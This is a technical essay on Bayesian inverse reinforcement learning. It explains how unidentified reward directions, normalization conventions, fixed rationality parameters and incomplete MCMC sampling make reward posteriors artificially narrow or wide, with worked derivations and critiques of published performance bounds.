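# How Reward Normalization and Slow Samplers Distort Uncertainty in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning

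## Background: reward posteriors and what behaviour leaves undetermined

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goals from its behaviour, representing them as a reward, a number that scores each situation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes down the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. Roboticists use inverse reinforcement learning for tasks that are easier to demonstrate than to specify, and researchers also use it to model how people and animals learn.

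Many rewards usually fit the same behaviour. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir proposed inferring a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single one. The analyst chooses a prior over reward functions and updates it on the observed behaviour with Bayes' rule to get a reward posterior. The spread of that posterior represents the remaining uncertainty, and later work uses it to bound how badly a policy might perform.

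### From rewards to behaviour

The standard setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability T(s,a,s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward R(s) for each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The value V(s) of a policy is the total reward it can expect from state s onwards, where each further step counts for a factor γ less than the one before. The Q-value is the same total for an agent that takes action a first and follows the policy afterwards:

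Q(s,a) = R(s) + γ Σ_s′ T(s,a,s′) V(s′)

Q*(s,a) is the Q-value of taking action a in state s and then acting optimally. A flawless agent picks the action with the largest Q* in every state.

Real demonstrators slip, and the usual model of their slips is the Boltzmann likelihood:

P(a|s,R) = exp(βQ*(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ*(s,b))

The sum runs over all actions b available in s. The rationality parameter β (Ramachandran and Amir write α) sets how reliably the demonstrator picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random. A demonstrator choosing between two actions whose Q* values differ by 1 picks the better one 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 3. The model treats the observed choices as independent given the reward, so the likelihood of a set of demonstrations is the product of their probabilities. The posterior is proportional to that product times the prior.

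Rankings are the other common kind of data. A person looks at two trajectories, that is, two records of the states an agent passed through, and marks the better one. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, the paper that introduced the method Bayesian REX, use a linear reward R(s) = w·φ(s). Here φ(s) is a list of k numbers describing the state, its features, and w holds one weight per feature. Write Φ_i for the sum of the features over trajectory i. The total reward of the trajectory is then w·Φ_i, and the Bradley-Terry likelihood that the person prefers j to i is

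P(i ≺ j | w) = exp(βw·Φ_j) / (exp(βw·Φ_i) + exp(βw·Φ_j))

This formula contains no Q-values, so evaluating it doesn't require solving a planning problem. The two likelihoods are otherwise similar. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat both as cases of one model, in which a person picks from a set of options with probability exponential in reward. The set contains two trajectories for a comparison, and every trajectory the person could have produced for a demonstration.

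Both formulas depend only on differences, either between Q-values in the same state or between the feature totals of two trajectories. A change to the reward that preserves all those differences cannot be detected from the data.

### Three rewards for one policy

Ramachandran and Amir illustrate the ambiguity with a four-state process, s0 to s3, in which the expert always takes action a1. In s1, this action leads back to s1 with probability 0.4, and to s2 or s3 with probability 0.3 each. All other moves are deterministic. A high reward at s1 (R1) explains the policy, because the expert keeps returning there. A high reward at s2 (R2) or s3 (R3) also explains it.

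The paper attaches no numbers to the three rewards, so the ones below are a derivation and not a reported result. Suppose that a1 leads to s1 from each of the other three states, and that a second action a2 leads to s0 from everywhere. Set γ = 0.9 and β = 10, and let each candidate reward be 1 in its own state and 0 elsewhere. Under R1, the value of s1 solves V = 1 + 0.9(0.4V + 0.6 × 0.9V), which gives 6.49, and the other states are worth 0.9 times that, or 5.84. In s0 the gap between the two actions is therefore 0.9 × (6.49 − 5.84) = 0.58, and the Boltzmann formula turns this into a 99.7% chance of a1. The same steps fill in the rest:

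| Reward | Chance of a1 in s1 | Chance of a1 in s0, s2 and s3 |
|---|---|---|
| R1 (high at s1) | 0.91 | 0.997 |
| R2 (high at s2) | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| R3 (high at s3) | 0.97 | 0.83 |

Action a1 is optimal in every state under all three rewards, so demonstrations from an expert who never errs could not distinguish them. An expert who sometimes errs should do so in s0 about one time in six under R2 but only about three times in a thousand under R1, so a long enough record would distinguish those two. However, R2 and R3 give exactly the same action probabilities in every state, so no number of demonstrations in this process can distinguish a preference for s2 from a preference for s3.

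### What the likelihoods cannot determine

Start with the simplest case, a constant c added to every reward. If the process never ends, every Q-value rises by c + γc + γ²c + …, which is k = c/(1 − γ). The softmax then becomes

exp(β(Q*(s,a) + k)) / Σ_b exp(β(Q*(s,b) + k)) = e^(βk) exp(βQ*(s,a)) / (e^(βk) Σ_b exp(βQ*(s,b)))

and the factor e^(βk) cancels. The demonstrations are exactly as probable as before.

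Adding a constant c to the reward changes behaviour if the agent can end the episode, because it makes longer episodes more or less attractive. It can also affect how trajectories are ranked, since it adds cL to the total reward of a trajectory with L steps. This shifts the difference between two trajectories by c(L_j − L_i), which is zero only when their lengths match. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that unlimited noisy comparisons between fragments of every length, including the empty one, determine the reward of every possible transition if β is known. With linear rewards, a constant shift is only possible if some combination of the features takes the same value in every state.

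Potential shaping is a much larger family. Let the reward depend on the whole transition, R(s,a,s′), pick any function h of the state, and set

R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The added terms telescope along a trajectory. The +γh(s′) from one step cancels the −h(s′) from the next, which is discounted by γ, leaving only −h of the starting state. Every Q*(s,a) therefore falls by h(s), which is the same for all actions in s, so it cancels in the softmax as the constant did. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves this in a few lines for a closely related model whose Q-value uses a smooth maximum instead of a hard one.

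Skalse and colleagues show that, for a known β, the Boltzmann policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and one other change, which moves reward between the possible successors of an action while keeping the average the same. Demonstrations sampled from the policy also leave the reward undetermined on transitions that the agent can never reach. Shaping also leaves comparisons between complete, infinitely long trajectories unchanged, provided h has the same value in all starting states.

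State-only rewards remove some of this ambiguity. Reward cannot be moved between successor states, because it does not depend on them. Most shaping is also ruled out, since γh(s′) − h(s) usually varies with the next state. A constant can still be added, since this is shaping with constant h. What other ambiguity remains depends on the transitions. Kang states that a state-only reward is determined up to a constant only if no non-constant h has an expected next value that is the same for all actions in each state.

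The four-state process fails this condition. Let h(s2) = −1, h(s3) = 1 and h = 0 elsewhere. The shaping term is +1 from s2, because the next state is s0 or s1, and −1 from s3. From s1, action a1 is equally likely to reach s2 and s3, so their contributions cancel. Adding this term to R3 gives R2, which is why the two rows of the table match. A reward in this example consists of four numbers, and the demonstrations leave two directions undetermined: adding a constant to all four, and raising the reward at s2 while lowering it at s3 by the same amount, or vice versa.

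Rankings also leave parts of the reward undetermined. These parts depend less on the environment than on the trajectories being compared. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a grid world with a rug, where the reward has one weight for walking on the rug, one for getting it dirty and one for reaching the goal. If a person compares a path around the rug with one across it, and both reach the goal, their answer gives information about the rug weight but none about the goal weight. A demonstration of one of these paths does give information about the goal weight, because the alternatives include paths that never reach the goal.

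In general, let u be a direction in weight space with u·(Φ_j − Φ_i) = 0 for every ranked pair. Then w and w + tu give the same likelihood for every number t. Ranking more pairs of the same trajectories may not eliminate any of these directions, because m trajectories form m(m − 1)/2 pairs but at most m − 1 of the feature differences are linearly independent. With five trajectories and ten features, ranking all ten pairs still leaves at least six independent directions undetermined.

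The curvature of the likelihood also reveals these directions. For the Bradley-Terry model, the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log-likelihood is β² Σ p(1 − p)dd^T, where d is the feature difference of a pair and p the predicted preference. This curvature is zero along u. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the corresponding matrix for demonstrations with linear rewards, also to measure which parameter directions the data can identify.

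A change of this kind, which leaves the probability of every possible observation of the given type the same, is an unidentified direction. A connected set of rewards with constant or nearly constant likelihood, falling off to the sides, is a flat ridge. Along an exactly flat one, Bayes' rule reduces to

P(w + tu | data) / P(w | data) = P(w + tu) / P(w)

so the shape of the posterior along the ridge is the shape of the prior.

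### Sampling from a reward posterior

The mean and quantiles of such a posterior rarely have formulas, and even its normalizing constant is an integral over all possible rewards. Analysts therefore draw samples with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), the simplest version of which is the Metropolis algorithm. At each step, the algorithm proposes a random reward near the current one, with steps in opposite directions equally likely. If the proposal has a higher posterior density, the algorithm moves there. If the proposal's density is, say, 0.3 times the current one, the algorithm moves with probability 0.3 and otherwise records the current reward again. It uses only the ratio of the two densities, so it doesn't need the normalizing constant, as *Bayesian Inference in Processing Experimental Data* points out. If the proposals can reach the whole distribution, the share of draws in any region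 approaches that region's posterior probability in the long run. With demonstrations, each new ratio requires new Q-values, which Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, PolicyWalk, computes efficiently.

How long a chain must run depends on mixing, the speed at which it loses its dependence on the starting point and covers the whole distribution. The early draws reflect the starting point more than the posterior, so practitioners usually discard them as burn-in, or warmup. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) illustrates this with a chain that starts far out on a posterior with three peaks and wanders in. Burn-in ends when the chain first enters the region that holds 95% of the probability. In practice, nobody knows where that region is. Margossian and Gelman (2023), in *For how many iterations should we run Markov chain Monte Carlo?*, suggest discarding roughly the first half of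 each chain as an initial choice. They split the squared error of an MCMC estimate into squared bias plus variance. Warmup mainly reduces the bias from the starting point, and the draws after it reduce the variance.

Those later draws still resemble their neighbours. Let ρ_t be the correlation between draws t steps apart. The autocorrelation time τ and the effective sample size (ESS) of N draws are

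τ = 1 + 2(ρ_1 + ρ_2 + ρ_3 + …)  and  ESS = N/τ

The ESS is the number of independent draws that would estimate the mean equally well, and the sampling error of that mean is the posterior standard deviation divided by √ESS. For this reason Hogg and Foreman-Mackey (2017), in *Data analysis recipes*, call the autocorrelation time τ the most important test of convergence. If the correlation between successive draws is 0.9 and shrinks by the same factor with each further step, τ is 19, and 10,000 draws are worth about 526 independent ones.

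Thinning means keeping only every m-th draw. It saves storage and makes the remaining draws look more independent, but it does not add precision. In the same example, keeping every tenth draw leaves 1,000 draws with a correlation of 0.35 between neighbours, and the ESS drops from 526 to about 483.

The ESS needed depends on the question. Margossian and Gelman estimated the recovery time in a school influenza outbreak from 4,000 draws, with an ESS of around 2,600, and got a median of 1.85 days. Runs with 40 draws and an ESS of about 20 gave medians between 1.79 and 1.86, which would be accurate enough for any medical purpose. But each quantity estimated from a chain has its own ESS. The same draws can estimate a mean well and a 5% quantile poorly, so Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, recommend a separate "tail" ESS, the smaller of the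 ESS values for the 5% and 95% quantiles.

A single chain can look perfectly settled while it covers only part of the posterior. Vehtari and colleagues show two chains that each fluctuate steadily around a level of their own. Either plot alone would pass inspection, and side by side they plainly disagree. The R-hat statistic puts a number on the disagreement. Run several chains from scattered starting points and cut each in half. For long chains,

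R-hat ≈ √(1 + variance of the half-chain means / average variance within a half-chain)

R-hat is close to 1 when all the half-chains agree. If two chains each have a standard deviation of 0.5, with one centred on 0 and the other on 1, the four half-chain means are 0, 0, 1 and 1, and their variance is 0.33. The variance within each half is 0.25, so R-hat is about 1.53.

Vehtari and colleagues advise running at least four chains and using the draws only if R-hat is below 1.01. They compute R-hat on the ranks of the draws, and again on the distances from the median to detect chains with the same centre but different widths. They also ask for a total ESS above 400, partly because R-hat is an estimate. In the influenza example, R-hat ranged from 0.95 to 1.22 across five runs of 40 draws, although the chains were by then nearly stationary.

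## When certainty about a reward is artificial

Along an exactly flat ridge, the posterior keeps the shape of the prior. To see how this affects reported uncertainty, split the reward into two parts (u, v) so that the likelihood depends on u alone. From here on, u stands for the part of the reward that the data can determine, and no longer for a direction they miss. Bayes' rule for data D then reads

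p(u, v | D) = p(D | u) p(u, v) / p(D)

Integrating over v gives p(u | D) = p(D | u) p(u) / p(D). Dividing the first equation by the second cancels everything that involves the data:

p(v | u, D) = p(u, v) / p(u) = p(v | u)

For any given u, the data tell us nothing more about v. The posterior of v on its own is an average of these conditional priors:

p(v | D) = ∫ p(v | u) p(u | D) du

The data can therefore change the distribution of v only if v and u are dependent under the prior. If the prior treats them as independent, p(v | D) = p(v) after any number of demonstrations.

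In the four-state process, v is the difference R(s2) − R(s3). Suppose the analyst knows that R(s0) = 0, which rules out constant shifts, and gives R(s2) and R(s3) independent normal priors with standard deviation 1. Demonstrations can determine the mean m of these two rewards. But R(s2) = m + v/2, where v is independent of m and has variance 2. As demonstrations accumulate, the standard deviation of R(s2) therefore falls from 1 towards 0.71, but never below it.

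Statisticians knew this result long before anyone applied it to rewards. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) cites Lindley's 1971 remark that a lack of identification causes no real difficulty for a Bayesian with a proper prior (one that integrates to 1). But *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models* (Poirier, 1998) points out that some quantities then have exactly the same distribution before and after the data. *Bayesian Inference in Partially Identified Models* (Gustafson, 2011) shows that, in the limit of unlimited data, the posterior for u shrinks to a single value and the posterior for v is the conditional prior p(v | u) at that value. *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models* (Giacomini and Kitagawa, 2020) accordingly calls the prior on u revisable and the conditional prior unrevisable.

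### Four sources of narrowness

Certainty about a reward is artificial when the posterior is narrow for reasons other than the data or a prior belief the analyst would defend. This happens either because a convention acts as a prior although nobody chose it as one, or because the sampler has not covered the posterior.

Collecting more data helps show whether a posterior is narrow because of the data, but some artificial certainty passes this test. With four times as many independent demonstrations, the standard deviation of a quantity the data determine roughly halves, while that of R(s2) above stops falling at 0.71. Florens and Simoni give an example of artificial certainty that passes. Each observation is normal with mean θ1 + θ2 and variance 1, so the data alone determine only the sum. With a prior that puts all its probability on the line θ2 = θ1, the data determine both parameters. Florens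 and Simoni call this kind of identification "fully artificial".

The following numbers are a derivation, not a result from the paper. Suppose the observations average 2, and take a flat prior along the chosen line:

| Constraint | Estimate of θ1 | Standard deviation, 100 observations | Standard deviation, 400 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ2 = θ1 | 1.00 | 0.050 | 0.025 |
| θ2 = 0 | 2.00 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
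| θ2 = 3θ1 | 0.50 | 0.025 | 0.0125 |

All three versions fit the data equally well, and in each the standard deviation halves when the amount of data quadruples. Yet their estimates are many standard deviations apart. The data provide information about the sum, and θ1 appears to be known only because of the constraint.

To detect this, a researcher can replace the constraint with another that allows the same range of predictions, then compare a quantity that means the same thing under both, such as which of two outcomes the demonstrator prefers. If the answer changes, it depends partly on the choice of constraint. Constraints less severe than a line can also have this effect. For instance, a reward box can allow v a different range at each value of u.

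The test of a prior belief is whether the analyst will state and defend it. Few people can tell from a prior's formula what it implies about v, so it helps to simulate. In *The Conventional Impulse Response Prior in VAR Models with Sign Restrictions*, Inoue and Kilian (2025) propose this for economic models that estimate how a shock, such as a rise in interest rates, spreads through the economy. They draw parameters from the prior, discard draws that violate the model's restrictions, compute the responses to the shock, and report the median and the 68% and 90% intervals of those responses. An analyst can do the same with rewards by drawing them from the prior without any demonstrations, computing v for each, and judging whether the resulting histogram is believable.

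Incomplete sampling is a different problem, because the posterior may be wide even though the draws are narrow. Running the chain longer, or starting others far away along the ridge, can expose this. If the pooled draws spread out, the chain caused the earlier narrowness. If they don't, the test is inconclusive, since all the chains may have missed the same region. It makes sense to run this check first, because the other comparisons usually rely on draws too.

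### Hard cases

Suppose a person ranks paths through the grid world with the rug, and their feet are clean on every path that crosses it. If β is known, the analyst can determine the weight u on walking on the rug from the rankings, but not the weight v on getting it dirty. The analyst expects people who dislike walking on the rug to dislike getting it dirty too, and so gives u and v standard normal priors with correlation 0.9. If the analyst then learns from the rankings that u = −2, a strong dislike, the posterior for v has a mean of −1.8 and a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.81) = 0.44, down from 1 in the prior.

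No ranking involved a dirty rug, but this certainty is legitimate if the analyst can support the 0.9, say with a survey of households. If the 0.9 was a software default, the same posterior is artificially certain. The definition therefore depends on where the prior came from, and nobody can apply it by looking at the posterior alone. Poirier's untouched quantity still exists here as v − 0.9u, which the prior makes independent of u.

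The rug also shows a limit of simulating the prior. The prior probability that v is above −1 is 84% overall but only 3% at u = −2. An analyst who looked only at the histogram of v could approve a prior without noticing how tightly it constrains v once u is known. In economics, Inoue and Kilian criticise earlier work for examining the prior at fixed values of the parameters that the data determine, because that differs from the overall prior researchers actually use. They are right about the difference, but with plentiful data the posterior of v is close to p(v | u) at a single u, so an analyst should be willing to defend that distribution as well.

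Choosing a uniform prior still means taking a position, because a prior that is uniform in one parameterization is usually not uniform in another. Let k be the number of minutes of delay that a demonstrator would accept to avoid breaking a cup, and suppose that the demonstrations contain no cups. The analyst is sure only that k lies between 0.1 and 10. A uniform prior on k gives a 91% chance that k is greater than 1. A uniform prior on 1/k, the number of cups per minute of delay, gives 9%, and one on log k gives 50%. The demonstrations cannot change these figures if the prior treats k as independent of the rest of the reward.

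Making the prior more diffuse may not help either. Richardson, Evans and Robins (2011), in *Transparent Parametrizations of Models for Potential Outcomes*, reanalysed a trial of a cholesterol drug in which some patients assigned to the drug never took it. The model sorts patients into eight types, and the prior was uniform over the proportions of the types. Changing two of the prior's eight parameters from 1 to 1.2 and 0.8 moved the posterior for the drug's average effect considerably, even though the smallest nonzero count in the data was 12. Experts suggested a more diffuse prior, with all eight parameters at 1/8, but this gave a posterior that had several peaks and was even more sensitive to the prior.

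The data contain no information about one group of patients, those who would never take the drug and did not improve without it, that would show what share of them the drug would have helped. Under the first prior, the small change moves the expected share from 50% to 60%. Under the diffuse prior, Richardson and colleagues changed the two parameters from 1/8 each to 3/16 and 1/16, which moves the expected share from 50% to 75%. The second change is smaller in absolute terms but larger in proportion, so the two are not quite comparable. Even so, a parameter of 1/8 favours shares near 0 or 1, which is a strong assumption for a prior meant to represent ignorance.

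A flat prior can also affect u. If the prior is flat over all allowed pairs (u, v), then p(u) is proportional to the length of the ridge at u. If the ridge at one value of u is ten times as long as at another, the first value starts with ten times the probability, and the data must favour the second by a factor of ten to make them equally probable. Cosmologists call this a volume effect. Kerscher and Weller (2024), in *On marginals and profiled posteriors for cosmological parameter estimation*, describe a model in which one parameter becomes less constrained as a second approaches zero, and the extra volume can pull the second parameter's posterior towards zero. They still recommend reporting such posteriors, which is reasonable if the analyst believes the flat prior. The prior's effect on u fades as data about u accumulate, unlike its effect on v.

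Whether artificial certainty does any harm depends on how the reward is used. In the four-state process, R2 and R3 differ only by potential shaping, so the difference in value between any two policies is the same under both rewards from any starting state. An analyst who is wrongly certain of R2 therefore still picks the right policy. But their estimate of the total return can be wrong, because the optimal policy is worth 1 more under R2 than under R3 when starting from s2.

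Suppose the agent moves to a new environment where it can go from s1 to either s2 or s3, and both lead straight back to s1. If the true reward is R3, always choosing s3 has value V = 0.9(1 + 0.9V) ≈ 4.74 from s1, and always choosing s2 has value 0. An analyst who is certain of R2 chooses s2 and expects 4.74. An analyst who assigns equal probabilities to R2 and R3 would see an even chance of getting nothing, and might ask the demonstrator before acting.

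### The objection that every posterior depends on its prior

A Bayesian may reply that this certainty isn't artificial. Every posterior depends on its prior, p(v | u) is part of the prior, and Bayes' rule was applied correctly. Inoue and Kilian make a good case that the inference is sound if the implied prior is proper and reflects the researcher's beliefs. They add that researchers can reasonably have views about values that the data can't separate, since their beliefs are about the economy and not a model's identifying assumptions.

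Gustafson shows that such beliefs can improve estimates. He simulated a trial with unlimited data but imperfect compliance, which leaves a range of possible treatment effects. One method truncated the prior for the effect to that range. Another used the full prior to calculate the distribution of the effect given the ends of the range, and typically placed about 15% more probability density on the true effect. However, he drew the true parameters from the prior that the second method used, so this is the gain from a correct prior. A prior adopted for some other reason might not help.

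The objection is right that dependence on a prior is not a defect, and the definition doesn't treat it as one. The definition concerns priors that the analyst would reject on seeing them. Such priors are common because people often adopt conventions for convenience. In the economic models, the usual method puts a uniform prior on the rotation matrices that separate one shock from another. Inoue and Kilian note that this prior was introduced for computational efficiency, and that empirical studies have not commonly checked what it implies about the responses. They examined several published models and found no patently unreasonable priors. Giacomini and Kitagawa, in a study of monetary policy, found that when the analyst restricts only the signs of the responses, the choice of this prior largely determines the standard results. The two findings are compatible because a reasonable prior can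 still largely determine the results, and readers need to know when it does.

A convenient prior does no harm if the analyst later corrects for it. Lee and Gustafson (2024), in *Issues of parameterization and computation for posterior inference in partially identified models*, sample with a "convenience prior" and then reweight the draws to match the prior the researcher specified. Two analysts may still disagree about whether a prior is defensible, and therefore about whether the resulting posterior is artificially certain. In reward learning, more data of the same kind may not settle the disagreement. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves that if people's attentiveness and default tendencies vary between comparisons in unknown ways, incompatible rewards can explain the same choice probabilities, however many choices one records.

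### Artificial diffuseness

The opposite error is artificial diffuseness, in which the posterior's spread reflects neither a gap in the data nor ignorance the analyst would defend. Suppose demonstrations in a process that never ends have determined all the differences between its states' rewards, and the prior lets the constant c added to every reward range uniformly from −10 to 10. Each state's reward then has a standard deviation of 5.8, which comes entirely from the prior's limits of ±10. A table of these standard deviations would make the analyst seem to know almost nothing, although the choice of policy doesn't depend on c.

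Raue, Kreutz and colleagues (2012), in *Joining Forces of Bayesian and Frequentist Methodology*, fit a cell biology model of a hormone and its receptor. The first experiment left several of the model's ten unknown parameters undetermined. To make the posterior proper, they restricted the parameters to between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁵, and warned that this artificial choice could bias the results. For one rate constant, the best fit was at about −1.8 on a log₁₀ scale, but most of the posterior draws lay above 0, on a long plateau where the fit was worse but nearly constant. This was probably because the plateau was wide, and its width depended on the upper limit they had chosen. When they added data from further experiments, the draws gathered near the original best fit.

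A sampler can cause the same error if its chains start at widely scattered points and the analyst doesn't discard the burn-in.

A prior can be deliberately weaker than the available knowledge without being artificially diffuse. Inoue and Kilian discuss such weakly informative priors, which are often used because the knowledge is hard to express as a distribution. An analyst who explains this choice has justified the extra width. But an analyst who knows that the demonstrator dislikes broken cups, and uses a prior symmetric around zero only because it is the software's default, will report doubt that nobody has about the sign of the weight on broken cups. A cautious performance bound computed from the resulting posterior can then lead the analyst to reject a policy they have good reason to think safe.

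## The size of the reward and the assumed reliability of the demonstrator

Multiplying a reward by a positive number λ multiplies the value of every policy by λ. The best policy remains the best, and each Q*(s,a) becomes λQ*(s,a). If the rationality parameter changes from β to β/λ at the same time, the two changes cancel:

(β/λ) × λQ*(s,a) = βQ*(s,a)

The Boltzmann likelihood of every demonstration therefore stays the same, and so does the Bradley-Terry likelihood of every ranking, which depends on βw·Φ. A reliable demonstrator with mild preferences behaves exactly like an unreliable one with strong preferences. The data can inform us about the product βR, but not about how it splits into β and R.

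*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives an example using the temperature, 1/β. If a person labels a pair of trajectories correctly 90% of the time, doubling the temperature lowers this to 75%, and so does halving the difference in return. Either change replaces the odds of a correct label with their square root, so they fall from 9:1 to 3:1.

### Fixing the norm, and fixing β as well

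Analysts usually remove this ambiguity with a normalization constraint, such as requiring the absolute values of the weights to sum to 1 (an L1 norm of 1). If β is free, the product θ = βw can still take any value except zero, with β = ‖θ‖ and w = θ/‖θ‖. The constraint therefore rules out only complete indifference, so it is a choice of units. Fixing β and leaving the norm free is also harmless.

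Fixing both the reward's norm and β is different because it assumes a particular level of noise in the demonstrator's choices: ‖θ‖ must then equal the chosen β. With an L1 norm of 1, for instance, the log-odds of preferring one trajectory to another cannot exceed β times the largest difference in any single feature.

*The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how restrictive it can be to fix both the size of the reward and the temperature. The paper infers how much a user cares about each of several qualities of a text from the user's choices between pairs of outputs. These weights are non-negative and sum to 1, and the method rescales the score differences of each pair so that the largest is 1 in absolute value, so the weighted difference lies between −1 and 1. If the temperature were also fixed at 1, every choice probability would lie between 27% and 73%, even for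 a user who never made a mistake. The method therefore infers the temperature along with the weights.

Fixing both numbers can also create certainty about features that the data never varied. The following example is a derivation. A reward has two weights with |w1| + |w2| = 1 and a uniform prior. A person compares 1,000 pairs of trajectories that differ only in the first feature, by one unit, and prefers more of it 731 times. The log-odds are 1, so the data determine that βw1 is about 1, with a standard deviation of 0.07. They contain no information about w2. But once the analyst fixes β, the norm supplies the rest:

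| Assumed β | Estimate of w1 | Estimate of \|w2\| | Standard deviation of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.036 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.007 |

All three versions fit the data equally well. The second feature matters as much as the first, four times as much, or nine times as much, depending on the assumed β, and each version gives its answer with high confidence. Only the sign of w2 remains uncertain. As in Florens and Simoni's example, collecting more data would not reveal that this certainty is artificial.

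### Data without errors

Suppose some weights w rank every compared pair as the person did, so that w·d > 0 for the feature difference d of each pair (preferred minus rejected). Multiplying the weights by t gives each comparison the probability

1 / (1 + exp(−tβw·d))

which rises towards 1 as t grows. The likelihood of the whole data set therefore never falls as the reward gets larger. The same is true of demonstrations. Let g_b = Q*(s,a) − Q*(s,b) be the amount by which the chosen action a beats action b. The probability of the choice is 1/Σ_b exp(−tβg_b), and if a is optimal, no g_b is negative, so this cannot fall either. It approaches 1, or 1/m if m actions tie for best.

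With such data, the prior alone limits the scale. To see how much this matters, take ten comparisons in which a correct answer always has the same log-odds x, and give x a uniform prior from 0 to some upper limit. These are the posterior medians of x:

| Upper limit of the prior | All ten answers correct | Nine of ten correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.4 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 51 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 501 | 2.5 |

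When all ten answers are correct, the posterior median is a little over half the limit, whatever the limit is. Without a limit, the posterior wouldn't integrate to 1. A single error changes this, because the probability of an error falls roughly as e^(−x). Flawless data therefore provide a lower bound on the demonstrator's reliability but no upper bound, and if rewards are restricted to a box, such data push them towards its boundary.

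If the analyst fixes the reward's norm and the data are flawless, a large β makes the likelihood almost constant over all the rewards that clearly explain every choice, and almost zero over those that don't. The posterior is then close to the prior restricted to the first group.

### Two published statements about scale

*Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) bounds the policy loss, which is how much lower a policy's return is than the optimal policy's under the demonstrator's true reward. Rescaling the reward can make this loss arbitrarily large or small, so Brown and Niekum require the weights to have an L1 norm of 1. They state that this excludes only the all-zero reward, since every other reward can be normalized.

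That is correct for optimal policies, which are the same for w and 0.1w. But Brown and Niekum also compute a likelihood with a fixed β, which they write as c, and there the two rewards predict different behaviour. With β = 50, the weights 0.1w describe a demonstrator who acts on w with β = 5. The constraint removes 0.1w and the other small rewards that would explain frequent mistakes. If β were free, the statement would hold for the likelihood too.

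The second statement comes from the appendix on Bayesian REX, where Brown and colleagues write that the ranking likelihood is "invariant to affine transformations" of the rewards. An affine transformation multiplies the reward by a number and adds a constant. As shown earlier, the constant cancels only for trajectories of equal length. Multiplying by a positive number preserves which trajectory has the higher return, but it changes the likelihood at a fixed β. For example, log-odds of 1 give the better trajectory a 73% chance of being preferred. Multiplying the weights by ten raises that chance to 99.995% and lowers the probability of the opposite preference from 27% to 0.005%.

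The mistake about multiplication doesn't affect the sampler, because Bayesian REX rescales every proposed weight vector to an L2 norm of 1 and so never compares two scales. However, Brown and colleagues use the mistaken statement to justify a prior that requires the lowest-ranked demonstration to have a non-negative return. They say this prior simply shifts the range of returns. Such a shift generally isn't possible when the weights have a fixed norm, so the prior instead excludes every weight vector that gives this demonstration a negative return.

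### Brown and Niekum's experiments

Brown and Niekum's bound uses the Value at Risk (VaR) of the policy loss. They draw rewards from the posterior by MCMC, compute the loss of the policy under each one, and sort the results. The 0.95 VaR is the loss that 95% of the posterior does not exceed. Since a finite sample estimates this quantile imperfectly, they go slightly further up the sorted list. With N draws, quantile α and a confidence level of 95%, they take the loss at position

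⌈Nα + 1.645√(Nα(1 − α)) − ½⌉

Their chains ran for 10,000 steps. Discarding the first 100 and keeping every 20th of the rest leaves 495 draws, so the bound is the 478th smallest loss instead of the 471st. The formula assumes the draws are independent and accounts only for sampling error, not for a wrong β.

Brown and Niekum tested the bound in 200 random grid worlds of 9 × 9 cells. Each cell had exactly one of eight features, moves went in the intended direction 70% of the time and sideways otherwise, and γ was 0.9. The true weights were random with an L1 norm of 1. Each demonstration was 100 steps long, and they set β to 100 because the demonstrations were flawless. The policy they evaluated was optimal for the reward with the highest posterior density.

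The VaR bounds were almost always at or above the true loss, and much tighter than a worst-case bound that doesn't account for how likely each reward is. When Brown and Niekum instead evaluated policies from an older learning method, the 0.95 VaR bound averaged 0.94 after one demonstration and 0.13 after nine, and the bound held 98% of the time. A bound from earlier theory averaged 143 and 48 in the same tests.

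In another experiment, Brown and Niekum varied β while the demonstrator took a random action 20% of the time. The bounds tightened as β rose. For β above 1 and up to 10, they were highly accurate and still tighter than the worst-case bound, but at β = 50 they were often below the true loss. Brown and Niekum attribute this to the method overfitting to the noise when it assumes that the demonstrations are optimal.

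Brown and Niekum's experiment with β also tests the scale convention, because it fixes the L1 norm of the reward weights w at 1. The likelihood depends on βw, whose L1 norm equals β. Setting β to 10 or 50 with a norm of 1 is therefore the same as setting the norm to 10 or 50 with β = 1, then dividing every loss by that norm. Brown and Niekum could have described their result as a finding about how large to let the reward be.

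A simplified corridor shows how strict β = 50 is. Moves always succeed, one cell gives a reward of 1 per step, and all others give 0. Five steps from the rewarding cell, moving towards it is worth 0.9 × 10 × (0.9⁴ − 0.9⁶) = 1.12 more than moving away. The odds of moving towards it rather than away are about 3 to 1 at β = 1 and 270 to 1 at β = 5. At β = 50 they are about 2 × 10²⁴ to 1, so a single wrong move practically rules out this reward function, even if it is the true one.

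The posterior must then favour rewards under which the observed mistakes lose little reward, and the norm constraint does not exclude them. Every cell has exactly one feature, so adding the same number to all eight weights adds a constant to the reward, which affects neither behaviour nor policy loss in these never-ending tasks. Shrinking the true weights to a tenth and then adding a constant to each to bring the L1 norm back to 1 gives weights that, at β = 50, predict exactly the same actions as the true weights at β = 5. But every policy loss under these new weights is a tenth of the true loss.

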